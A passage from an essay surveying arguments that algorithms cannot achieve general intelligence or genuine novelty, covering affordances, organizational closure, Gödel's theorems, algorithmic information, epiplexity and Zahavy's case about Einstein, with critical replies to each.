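In 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Some commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. If the conceptual space consists of all legal games of Go, the move was exploration, because the rules of the game stayed the same. In Wiggins's terms, the move was always in $C$, but human players' search habits $T$ seldom led them to it. If the space is instead the accepted style of professional play, the move broke one of that style's rules and was closer to a transformation. The move involved no apparent new primitive, since it only placed a stone on the board. Players might have gained a new primitive if they drew a general principle from the move and used it in many later games. The definition of open-endedness applies only to AlphaGo's play over the course of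 its training, not to a single move.

A new proof by known methods is also exploratory, and it can be H-creative even though the theorem followed from the axioms all along. Dismissing it as mere recombination would repeat the mistake Turing described, of assuming that anyone who knows the axioms also knows what follows from them. The proof needs no new primitive, but an intermediate result within it may become one if mathematicians use it in many other proofs. Adding to the number of proved statements is not enough for genuine novelty. A program that proves that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 2 + 1 = 3, and so on never repeats itself, but an observer can soon predict each result.

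Negative numbers are a clear case of transformation. Someone who has only zero and the positive whole numbers can't solve $x + 5 = 3$, because the rules forbid subtracting a larger number from a smaller one. Dropping that rule gives the answer −2 and also simplifies quadratic equations. Algebraists without negative numbers had to treat $x^2 + bx = c$, $x^2 + c = bx$ and $x^2 = bx + c$ as different kinds of equation, each with its own method. Negative numbers allow all three to be written as $x^2 + px + q = 0$ and solved with one formula.

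Yet mathematicians can also build negative numbers from pairs of whole numbers. They represent −2 by pairs such as (3, 5) and (0, 2), in which the second number is larger by two, and define addition and multiplication for such pairs. So a system that had whole numbers and could form pairs already had what it needed to build negative numbers. The hard step was seeing that the construction was worth adopting. A checker that accepted only positive whole numbers would have rejected −2. This illustrates what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap, the difficulty of judging a new primitive by standards that predate it.

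## Whether an algorithm can find uses nobody listed

Cao and Yang think that current AI rarely adds a new concept on its own. Some critics think that no algorithm ever could. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from an everyday skill, using an object for something its maker never intended. They conclude that AGI is impossible for any program a digital computer could run, including one that controls a robot. (Andrea Roli is a computer scientist, and Stuart Kauffman, like Jaeger, is a biologist.)

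Their central term, *affordance*, comes from the psychologist James Gibson and means a possible use or obstacle that an object presents to an agent with goals. A step lets someone climb, and a locked door keeps someone out. Affordances depend on the agent as well as the object, since the same step is an obstacle to a person in a wheelchair.

In outline, the argument runs:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to find and exploit new affordances.
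2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with a predefined set of objects, properties and relations, and with what follows from them.
4. Therefore an algorithm cannot find new affordances.
5. Therefore no algorithm is generally intelligent, with or without a body.

### The engine block and the coconut

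Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. Its makers meant it to power a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. They call the number of uses indefinite, meaning that nobody can know it, even if it is finite. Nobody can deduce one use from another either. For example, knowing that the block is heavy enough to be a good paperweight doesn't tell us whether its corners are hard enough to crack coconuts.

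They contrast this with an automated planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The planner could work out the coconut trick, but only if its programmer had told it three things: the block has hard, sharp corners, hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and coconuts are breakable. They compare the planner's world to Lego, which allows a vast number of structures but only with the connections the bricks provide. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join and cut the bricks in ways that no list of connections covers.

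Roli and colleagues then imagine a robot that has to open coconuts. Throwing them at a wall doesn't work, and its only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. It may also push the block to the left. They ask how the robot could determine that the hardness will be useful and the movement won't. If the solution takes several steps, and none follows from the others, they think the robot has no way to measure its progress until a coconut opens, so it would succeed only by luck.

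Roli and colleagues then turn to symbol grounding, Harnad's question of how a symbol such as "horse" comes to be connected with horses. Before the robot can make such a connection, it must detect which of the countless patterns from its sensors deserve a new concept. They link this to the *frame problem*, the difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a situation. In their view, relevance depends on goals, which an algorithm lacks.

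### Why they think only organisms have goals

They base their account of goals on how living things maintain themselves. Jaeger illustrates this with a cell in *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026. Enzymes join amino acids into chains, which fold into working proteins only if conditions inside the cell, such as acidity, are right. Proteins in the cell's membrane maintain those conditions by letting substances in and out. The enzymes and membrane proteins are themselves folded chains, so each process depends on the products of the others.

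Biologists call this *organizational closure*. The cell still needs food and energy from outside, but it makes the parts that keep its processes going. Computers get their parts from factories. Jaeger considers a computer that controls its own factory and objects that something must also build the factory's machines. A factory that could make all its own machines would avoid this regress, much as a cell does. Jaeger says nobody is close to inventing such technology, but that doesn't prove it is impossible.

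A cell that stops maintaining itself dies. Roli and colleagues infer that it has the goal of staying alive and that things can be good or bad for it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has goals in this sense, though it has no thoughts. An algorithm doesn't have to do anything to keep existing, and *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* points out that people can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance. Roli and colleagues conclude that nothing matters to an algorithm, so it has no basis for treating hardness as more relevant than a movement to the left.

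But the robot in their example does have a goal, because its designers told it to open coconuts. To show that it must fail, Roli and colleagues would have to show that a goal from outside cannot make anything relevant. A worker whose employer tells him to open coconuts can notice the engine block even if he has no interest in coconuts. He has other goals, such as earning a living, but it isn't clear why noticing a hard corner would require them. He does need a way to tell an open coconut from a closed one, and a camera could give a robot that. Similarly, a proof checker can test whether a proof is valid without a list of valid proofs.

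If general intelligence includes choosing one's own goals, as it does in Jaeger's definition, organizational closure supports a more direct argument that does not depend on whether a robot can open a coconut. The argument is that algorithms lack closure, so they have no goals of their own and are not generally intelligent.

### Finding without a list

A program may be able to find something even if nobody can list it in advance. Nobody can list all the spam that people will ever send, and spam has no sharp boundary. Spam filters still catch messages that nobody has seen before by examining each message's features when it arrives. People don't have a complete list of uses for an engine block either.

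Kauffman and Roli (2021) go further in *The world is not a theorem*, claiming that set theory does not apply to affordances and that a mathematical theory of them is therefore impossible. Even if this is true, a program may be able to find particular affordances without a general theory, just as programs can settle many particular cases of the halting problem even though none can solve it in general.

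The argument began as a claim about evolution. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argued that no physical law determines how life evolves, because nobody can state in advance the niches that organisms will occupy. This is controversial even in biology. Bugbee, in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, concludes that Kauffman fails to show that some possibilities cannot be fully described in advance. *Stuart Kauffman's metaphysics of the adjacent possible* (2023) finds it unclear how his supporters could develop the metaphysics his theory needs. Even if Kauffman were right, the robot would only have to find one use for an object in front of it, which does not require predicting the future of life.

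Roli and colleagues are right that a good paperweight isn't necessarily a good nutcracker. But a system can start from the block's shape, weight and hardness instead, as the planner did. They don't count this as discovering a new affordance, because the relevant properties were already in the program. However, most people who cracked a coconut this way would also know beforehand that hard corners break things.

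This creates a problem for the argument. The planner can find affordances if combining known properties in a new way counts as finding one. If only discovering a new kind of property counts, much human improvisation doesn't qualify either. In Roli and colleagues' example, someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag and holds it in place with duct tape. The person presumably already knew that wax keeps water out and that tape sticks. A system that could only combine known properties would still match much of what people do when they improvise.

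Roli and colleagues also say that all algorithms operate deductively. This is true in the sense that each step follows from the program, its stored data, its input and any random numbers it uses. But following exact rules does not restrict a program to conclusions that follow logically from what it already represents. For example, a program that fits a line through past measurements follows the rules of arithmetic, but its prediction of the next measurement may still be wrong.

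### The space of possible sentences

For Roli and colleagues, an algorithm can produce novelty only by forming new combinations in a space of possibilities that may be vast but is fixed in advance. For a language model this is literally true. Its vocabulary is fixed, and so is the set of texts of any given length. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of texts with 18 tokens is

$$100{,}000^{18} = 10^{90}.$$

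Suppose one of these token sequences tells the reader to hold a coconut firmly and bring it down on the corner of an engine block. That sequence was in the set before anyone thought of the idea. The set also contains short explanations of concepts that nobody has formed yet, because an author can spell a new word with existing tokens. The alphabet is also a predefined set, but it doesn't prevent writers from having new ideas.

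Whether the model's search reaches the sentence depends on the probability it gives each correct token. Choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce the sentence about once in $10^{90}$ attempts. If the model gave each correct next token a probability of 0.1, it would produce the sentence about once in $10^{18}$ attempts, which is still too rare to be practical. With a probability of 0.5 for each token, it would need about 260,000 attempts on average. Training can therefore make a sentence likely enough to find without adding anything to the space. It can also leave a valuable idea so improbable that the model will never produce it, but this limit on search may change with the training, the prompt or the number of attempts.

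A system can produce the sentence without understanding it or recognising that it is a good idea. A text-only predictor cannot test the advice, but a robot can try it and see whether the coconut opens. The robot needs enough attempts, though, and Roli and colleagues have a point about long sequences of actions. Suppose the task takes five steps and the robot can choose among 20 actions at each. With no sign of progress before the end, it may have to try all $20^5 = 3.2$ million sequences. If it can recognise each correct step as it takes it, it needs at most $5 \times 20 = 100$ trials.

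Roli and colleagues assume that the robot cannot recognise progress, but do not prove this for every algorithm. A robot that had learned how hard objects affect brittle ones could predict which actions were promising before trying them. It could also start from a language model trained on descriptions of people breaking nuts. Some problems may offer no such clues, but then people also have to rely on luck. They cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem and compared his work to stumbling around in dark rooms until he found each light switch. They say such insights are not algorithmic, but his description also fits a search algorithm that tries options until one works.

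### Concepts that no programmer wrote

The planner gets its concepts from a programmer, but a neural network learns many of its own. The Othello networks formed partial representations of the board without being given a description of it. Roli and colleagues anticipated this objection, and reply that the algorithm and its training still implicitly determine the network's concepts, and that the network's designers choose the measure of success. Without such a measure, they argue, nothing would steer the network toward useful patterns rather than accidental ones.

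Roli and colleagues are right that learning needs some standard of success. But designers who choose a network's inputs and its measure of success usually cannot predict which features it will learn. Evolution likewise gave people eyes and drives they did not choose. If a concept counts as predefined whenever it results from a system's initial design and later experience, human concepts are predefined too. They could answer that people, unlike networks, have goals of their own, but that objection would be about goals rather than concepts.

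One of their own examples shows how a program's input affects what it can find. It is a riddle made up of sums that have no simple algebraic solution. The solution is to count the closed loops in the digits, so that an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one. A program given only the numbers' values could not find this, while one given a picture of the page would have the information it needs but might still fail to notice the loops.

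They also discuss the objection that machines often surprise people. They reply that a chess program's move may be unexpected but still follows from the program and the position. They are right that surprise proves little, as Turing's number program showed. But a new proof also follows from its axioms, and it can still be original.

Jaeger has since restated the argument in terms of small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because its rules define every legal move. In a large world, clues are scarce and ambiguous, and an agent has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) calls this ability *relevance realization* and argues that no algorithm can fully capture it. *Algorithmic mimicry* supports this claim with a regress argument. To search for what is relevant, a program needs a defined set of options,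 but defining that set requires first determining what is relevant, which would require another search.

The regress shows that a system cannot settle every question of relevance by explicit search. Organisms stop the regress with evolved abilities, such as a bacterium's ability to tell nutrients from toxins. A trained network could stop it with learned tendencies to respond to some features and ignore others. Jaeger and colleagues also describe relevance realization as a Darwinian process, in which an organism tries competing strategies and adjusts them based on the results. Programs can do this too. Jaeger and colleagues reply that an organism's goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another, so there is never a fixed space of possibilities. But as with the space of sentences, a program's fixed space does not show that a useful action lies outside it.

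### If physics is computable

Roli and colleagues accept that living things obey the ordinary laws of physics, which leads to another objection. If an algorithm could simulate any physical process as accurately as necessary, it could simulate a person looking for a way to open a coconut. A robot controlled by that simulation would find the engine block whenever the person would have. So if people can discover new affordances, such an algorithm could too.

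*Algorithmic mimicry* replies that Turing's theory describes a human activity, calculating by fixed rules, and that applying it to all of nature confuses a model with the thing it represents. A simulated storm, for example, makes nobody wet. But some simulations do produce the real thing: a program that simulates a chess player makes real chess moves, and one that simulated an adviser would give real advice. If AGI is defined by performance, a simulation of a person only has to match the person's behaviour. The objection is weakest in assuming that physics is computable, which nobody has proved. But even if physics is not computable, Jaeger would still have to show that brains use the uncomputable part and that intelligent behaviour depends on it.

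In his 2026 essay, Jaeger argues that simulations of living things must fall short because the processes in a cell are *collectively impredicative*, meaning that each has to be defined in terms of the others. He says this makes it impossible to define all the states the cell could be in. His example of a harmless impredicative definition is "the biggest fish in the pond", which picks out a fish by referring to a group that includes it. A program can find that fish by comparing the sizes of all the fish. Mutual definition is not an obstacle in itself either. The equations $x = y + 1$ and $y = 2x - 3$ define each number in terms of the other, and a program can work out that $x = 2$ and $y = 1$. A cell is far more complicated, but Jaeger needs more than circularity to show that it is uncomputable.

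Jaeger, like Roli and colleagues, appeals to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no single formal model captures everything an organism can do. Both compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But Jaeger concedes in *Algorithmic mimicry* that programs can emulate self-producing processes, and Roli and colleagues concede that people can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed.

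If so, every model misses some behaviour, but there may be no single behaviour that every model misses. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Roli and colleagues' concession even implies that, for any behaviour an organism shows, somebody could write a model that includes it. They could still reply that an AGI would have to be one particular program, which would miss something. But every person also fails to think of many possible uses for an engine block, and a machine could miss as many and still match human performance.

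*The Cyborg Myth* applies the same reasoning to a thought experiment in which engineers replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with devices that do the same job. Jaeger objects that nobody can list everything a neuron might do, so nobody can be sure that a replacement is equivalent. This is a good reason to doubt that the procedure would preserve a particular mind, but much weaker evidence against AGI, which does not have to copy anyone's neurons.

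### What a machine would be unable to do

If a robot cracked a coconut on an engine block without being programmed to, Roli and colleagues could say that the possibility was implicit in its training. They take a similar view of Avida, a computer simulation in which digital organisms evolve and sometimes become predators or parasites, because the programmers had already determined what could serve as food, even though the results may surprise an observer. No single example can refute their argument if any success can count as implicit in this way.

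Roli and colleagues consider the objection that an advanced algorithm and a true agent might behave so similarly that nobody could tell them apart. They call it "quite serious" and admit that, in that case, their argument might have no practical importance. People do mistake simple mechanisms for agents, as with a dot of light in a San Francisco museum that seemed to dodge visitors' hands. Roli and colleagues reply that organisms are not an illusion of this kind, because their account of agency also explains how living things maintain and repair themselves. This supports the view that organisms are agents, but it does not show that an algorithm would behave differently.

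In Brain Inspired's July 2026 podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, Jaeger says that the design of algorithmic systems prevents them from overcoming the frame problem, and that his argument is not empirical. He also says that current AI shows plenty of intelligent behaviour if intelligence only means solving problems, but he predicts that companies that replace people with AI will discover that it lacks judgment. *Algorithmic mimicry* likewise claims that algorithms cannot compete with people when a situation calls for common sense or a new way of framing an ill-defined problem.

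These are claims about performance, so evidence can count against them. Researchers could, for example, give people and machines unfamiliar objects and compare the uses they find. If machines did as well, Jaeger could still say they were only mimicking judgment, but he would have to give up the claim that they cannot compete. Roli and colleagues also predict that simulated evolution will never produce anything truly new. To test this, they would have to say beforehand what counts as truly new and what as already implicit in the program.

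Roli and colleagues' argument also does not cover every possible machine. Replying to the objection that new technology might overcome the problem, they say that robots built from living cells might avoid the limits of algorithms. In the July interview, Jaeger agrees that people might one day build a device with judgment, but he expects its design to be radically different from that of today's computers. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, makes the more modest argument that digital computing is inherently less efficient than processing that depends on the particular material doing it, and that this affects how likely human-like AGI is in the near term. If she is right, this inefficiency could make human-like AGI impractical on digital computers, but not impossible.

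## Proofs from logic and information theory

Rapaport objected that Landgrebe and Smith claimed a mathematical impossibility without proving one. Other authors have offered proofs, based on theorems about what an algorithm can prove or how much information it can produce. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) explains that developers write AI systems in ordinary programming languages, so a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could compute whatever these systems compute. Any limit on Turing machines therefore applies to language models too. It is less clear that general intelligence requires the abilities the theorems rule out, or that people have those abilities.

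### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, proved in 1931, concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. Suppose that a system S covers ordinary arithmetic and proves only true statements. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, then G would be false, but S proves only true statements. So S cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

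The philosopher John Lucas used this theorem in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a computer, and the physicist Roger Penrose later elaborated the argument. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some program M captures everything a human mathematician could ever establish about arithmetic.
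2. If M proves only truths, there is a true statement G(M) that M cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can recognise that G(M) is true.
4. She can therefore do something M cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same goes for any other program.

The usual reply is that the third step assumes the mathematician can know that M is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* M is consistent, then G(M) is true, and M can prove that conditional as well. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent M cannot prove its own consistency, and the mathematician has no evident way to prove it either. M would be an enormously complicated description of her own reasoning, and people have misjudged the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms he took to be truths of logic, but in 1902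 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

Turing had considered this kind of argument in 1950. He accepted that every machine has such limits but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of them.

If Lucas and Penrose were right, no algorithm could be equivalent to a human mind, but this would not show that an algorithm must fail at ordinary intellectual work. The only statement M is sure to miss is one about M itself, and a well-educated adult may never have to judge such a statement.

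### Gödel's theorem and grounding

Two preprints from 2025, both by a single author, try to prove the grounding barrier instead. (A preprint is a paper that its author makes public without waiting for peer review.) One of them uses Gödel's theorem, in four stages:

1. A purely symbolic system cannot ground its symbols, because by definition it has no connection to anything outside itself.
2. A finite, fixed stock of ready-made meanings does not solve the problem. If a truth counts as grounded when the system can derive it from that stock, a Gödelian argument shows that the system cannot define, consistently and completely, which truths are groundable.
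3. The system cannot infer a new meaning from its existing rules. Something outside the rules has to add it, like a new axiom, and this happens through transduction, the conversion of physical signals into symbols.
4. No fixed algorithm can simulate this process, so a system needs bodily interaction with the world.

The first step is true by definition, but it leaves open whether a text-only predictor is such a system. Mandelkern and Linzen would say that the predictor's words are already connected to the world through their history.

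The next stage of the argument rests on the doubtful assumption that grounding is a kind of proof. Gödel's theorem shows that a system leaves some statements undecided, not that its symbols refer to nothing. Someone who cannot settle whether a Gödel sentence is true may still understand every symbol in it. A fixed stock of meanings can also be useful without settling every truth, since a minimum set of grounded words is enough for learning the rest of a dictionary.

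The claim that additions must come from outside is plausible for a word like "lemon", but not for everything that goes beyond a given system. *Informal Concepts in Machines* (2010) describes a machine that extends its own stock of functions. Suppose a program produces an endless list of functions $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$, each of which gives an answer for every whole number. The machine defines a new function by

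$$g(n) = f_n(n) + 1.$$

| | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(n) = n$ | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| $f_2(n) = 2n$ | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| $f_3(n) = n^2$ | 1 | 4 | **9** |
| $g(n)$ | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The new function is not on the list because it differs from $f_1$ at 1, from $f_2$ at 2, and so on. The machine can add it to the list and repeat the step. A program without a camera or body can similarly extend an axiom system by adding the system's Gödel statement.

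Everything such a program will ever produce forms a single list, and the same construction still gives a function missing from it. In this sense, a fixed procedure for updating a system remains incomplete. But if human thinking also follows a fixed procedure, it is incomplete in the same way.

For closed systems, the argument supports a claim Harnad had already made on other grounds. A text-only predictor has no transduction of its own, even with a proof checker added, but a model connected to the world through a camera does. That model's learning algorithm may be fixed, but what it learns also depends on signals the algorithm does not determine. The argument would exclude this model only if the impossibility of simulating contact with the world also made actual contact impossible.

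### The shortest program for a string

The other preprint makes a similar case with algorithmic information theory. The field's central idea is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. A million-digit string that repeats "01" has low complexity because an 18-character Python program, `print("01"*500000)`, prints it. Changing the programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on $x$.

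Most strings have no such shortcut. *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023) shows by counting that some strings cannot be compressed at all. There are $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$, but only $2^n - 1$ shorter programs. For three digits, that is eight strings and seven shorter programs, counting the empty one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the chance that a program at least $c$ bits shorter can produce a random string is below $2^{-c}$. When $c$ is 20, the chance is less than one in a million.

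Finzi and colleagues also state a rule about what happens when a program $f$ transforms a string $x$:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The reason is simple. One way to print $f(x)$ is to run the shortest program for $x$ and then apply $f$, with a few fixed instructions to join the two. The shortest program for $f(x)$ cannot be longer than that.

For example, let $x$ be 1,000,000 and let $f$ list all the primes up to $x$. The list contains 78,498 primes and about 460,000 digits. A program of under a hundred characters can print it, so the list's complexity is tiny. A closed computation cannot produce an output much more complex than its program and input, and people sometimes call this *conservation of information*.

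Chaitin's theorem, as stated in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), is that no formal system can prove that a string $x$ has complexity $K(x) \ge c$ once $c$ is large enough. Suppose a reliable theory could prove that a particular string has complexity above 20,000 bits. A program could then search the theory's proofs in order until it found such a proof, and print the string. If the theory and the search instructions take 10,000 bits and the number 20,000 takes another 15, then a program of about 10,015 bits has printed a string that supposedly requires more than 20,000. This is a contradiction, so the theory has no such proof, even though almost all very long strings are that complex. The paper avoids the limit by proving lower bounds for typical inputs without proving one for any particular input.

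### Grounding as compression

On this basis, the second preprint defines grounding as compression. A "world" is a string of data, and a system grounds it by finding a shorter program for it. The argument again has four stages:

1. Almost all possible worlds are random strings, so a purely symbolic system cannot ground them.
2. For any system specialised in one world, an adversary can construct another that it cannot compress.
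3. Adapting to a new world requires new information, in the form of a shorter program, which the system cannot deduce from its existing code.
4. By Chaitin's theorem, no learning algorithm can comprehend or model a world whose complexity provably exceeds its own.

The claim about random worlds is true, but it applies to people as well as machines. A random string has no pattern to find, whether or not the learner has a body. The world people live in is evidently not random, since a few laws predict the movements of the planets. An adversary who always knows which digit a person will guess next can defeat that person too, by choosing the other digit.

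A system's code cannot contain every world's pattern, but once the data have arrived, a program can look for a shorter description by running all shorter programs side by side until one prints the data. This search would take far too long in practice, but it shows that the new description does not have to come from outside with the data.

The last stage does not follow from Chaitin's theorem, which only limits proofs that a particular string is complex. The theorem does not prevent a program from receiving such a string, storing it and finding regularities in it. A small camera program can fill a large disc with photographs whose combined complexity far exceeds the program's own.

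Compression also seems to be the wrong measure of grounding. The Alignment Forum essay *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read. A short key would let people learn many facts about the world from it, but finding the key would not change how compressible the text is. If a text can lose or regain its meaning without becoming more or less compressible, its meaning cannot consist in its compressibility.

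### What processing cannot add

A related theorem, the *data processing inequality*, gives a better account of what a text-only predictor is missing. It uses Claude Shannon's measure of information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $W$ be the fact that someone wants to know, $X$ the data about it, and $Y$ anything computed from those data. Then

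$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W),$$

so processing the data never makes them more informative about $W$.

Suppose someone tosses a coin in another room, and a witness reports the result but gets it wrong one time in ten. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the report removes about 0.53 bits on average. No amount of translating, summarising or thinking about the report can raise that figure. But a second witness, equally unreliable and making mistakes independently, raises the total to about 0.74 bits.

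This is a real barrier for a text-only predictor. If its training text carries no information about a fact, neither will the model, whatever its size. But the same would be true of a person who had only that text, and the theorem does not establish how much information the text carries about lemons or anything else. The limit does not apply in the same way to a model connected to the world, because each observation or experiment can add information that the text lacks. Random numbers from a physical source also add information that the program did not contain, though it need not be about anything useful.

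An experiment used as a verifier opens the system in this way because its result depends on the world. A proof checker only applies rules that somebody has already written down, so a model trained with one can remain closed in the information-theoretic sense.

### New knowledge from a closed system

Closed systems can still produce knowledge that is new to everyone. Fermat's last theorem was an open problem for more than 350 years, yet a short program could search for a proof. Given the axioms, the rules of proof and the statement of the theorem, it would check every possible text in order of length until it found a valid proof. By the conservation rule, the proof it found would contain hardly any information beyond the axioms and the statement. But the search would be impractical, because even a proof of 1,000 binary digits could require about $10^{301}$ attempts.

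Shannon's measure applies only to things that could have turned out differently, which excludes theorems. So neither measure captures what mathematicians gained when Wiles found his proof. If the conservation rule implied that a machine could not discover a theorem, it would imply the same about a mathematician working alone from the axioms.

Finzi and colleagues make the same point with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and other games without studying any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm take up little space, so the conservation rule implies that AlphaZero learned very little. Yet it played at a superhuman level and stored megabytes of information in its weights. They think the paradox arises because both classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out all of AlphaZero's training immediately from the code.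 For anyone with limited computing power, having the code is very different from having the results of running it.

Their alternative, *epiplexity*, measures how much structure an observer can extract from data within a time limit. The observer looks for the model that minimises the length of the model's program plus the length of the data when encoded using the model. The length of that program is the epiplexity. The remaining information counts as randomness, even if a faster observer could predict it.

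Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight possible cases, so eight bits are enough to specify any rule. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the result. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models soon learned all there was to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress, because they could not distinguish the results from random noise. With rule 54 they kept improving as they received more computing power, and learned much more structure than with the other two. The three rules were equally short and were applied the same number of times, but they gave the models very different amounts to learn.

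A model can also learn a method that the source of its data never used. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from tables that gave the probability of each of eight symbols following another. They showed a model the sequences along with incomplete tables. To predict well, the model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had seen so far, whereas the program that generated the sequences had only looked them up.

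These results refute the idea that a closed computation cannot yield anything new to learn. They are weaker evidence that it can yield useful discoveries because epiplexity, as Finzi and colleagues note, does not measure whether a structure will help with any particular task.

### Proofs that no algorithm can be creative

Mappouras and Rossides (2025) argue for the novelty barrier in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*. They define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field in a way that unlocks previously unknown "functional capabilities". They claim to prove formally that no algorithm can show a capability it did not already contain, although it can combine and rearrange existing ones. If the proof is correct, it applies to every system that runs on a digital computer.

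What the theorem rules out depends on the meaning of "already present". AlphaZero could not play chess well before training. If its later skill was already present because it followed from the initial program, the theorem does not rule out superhuman chess or, for the same reason, new proofs. If the skill was not already present, AlphaZero is a counterexample. The theorem's exception for combinations is equally broad, because every program is a combination of a few basic machine operations.

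*The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that for any program there is some problem on which its answer falls short of the best one by at least a given amount. This assumes a set of problems that no program could list. Even if the conclusion holds, a program could still do better than every human on every problem anyone has posed. The proof sketch also relies on the fact that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is close to optimal. This fact does not rule out a program that is close to optimal, just as the undecidability of the halting problem does not rule out programs that halt.

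## Whether scientific discovery needs bodily experience

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Albert Einstein's theory of gravity to argue that novelty requires grounding. He argues that Einstein reached the theory by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a language model has no such bodily experience to draw on.

### The jump from experience to axioms

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, bases his account of discovery on Einstein's letter to Maurice Solovine. In this account, the scientist begins with sense experience and jumps to axioms, the unproven assumptions of a theory. The scientist then deduces consequences from the axioms and compares them with experience.

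Zahavy classifies the jump using three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. A rule is like a function in programming, a case like its input, and a result like its output.

| Inference | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | Rain wets the lawn and it rained, so the lawn is wet |
| Induction | Cases and results | Rule | The lawn was wet after every rainy night, so rain wets the lawn |
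| Abduction | Rule and surprising result | Case, or a new rule | Rain wets the lawn and the lawn is wet, so perhaps it rained |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction. He even finds it plausible that a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could derive general relativity, the finished theory of gravity. But he doesn't think it could have come up with those assumptions:

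1. The axioms could not come from deduction, because deduction has to start from axioms.
2. They could not come from induction, because almost no data contradicted Isaac Newton's theory.
3. They came from abduction, which Einstein carried out by simulating a bodily experience.
4. Language models cannot simulate bodily experience.
5. Therefore language models cannot make such a jump.

The conclusion follows only if Einstein's route was the only one available.

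Zahavy's definition of abduction also covers two very different achievements. Someone who infers rain from a wet lawn uses a rule she already has, whereas Einstein needed a new one. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease, but denies that they can do "manipulative abduction", which invents a cause nobody has yet put into words. The January preprint uses that term but does not explicitly state the concession. The version for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, *Position*, keeps the preprint's abstract, including the claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

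### Discovery as compression

Zahavy is arguing against a view that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out in 2008, that discovery consists in finding shorter descriptions of data. Suppose someone records 100 positions of a falling ball at 10 bits each, or 1,000 bits in all. A law of falling might take 50 bits to write down and leave 2 bits of error per position, for a total of 250 bits. If $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the lengths of the description before and after learning the law, the learner's progress is

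$$L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}} = 1000 - 250 = 750 \text{ bits}.$$

In Schmidhuber's view, the reward that drives a curious mind is progress in finding shorter descriptions of what it observes. Random noise offers no reward because it has no shorter description, and a familiar pattern offers none because the learner has already found it.

Zahavy objects that Einstein had almost nothing to gain by reducing prediction errors. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data extremely well. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifted slightly faster than the theory predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. They first measured the bending of starlight by the sun years after Einstein had published his theory. Zahavy thinks a program that learned by reducing its prediction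 errors would have added Vulcan instead of rethinking space and time.

Adding a planet was reasonable, since the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. So Zahavy is probably right that prediction error alone would not have led a program to general relativity in 1907. This is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' experiment, in which a transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law.

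The argument applies to a program trained on the positions of planets, but a language model trains on what people write, including their arguments about what is wrong with current theories. It can also look for a contradiction while answering a question, without any change to its weights. So an error signal in training is not the only thing that could direct it to a problem.

### What physicists already knew

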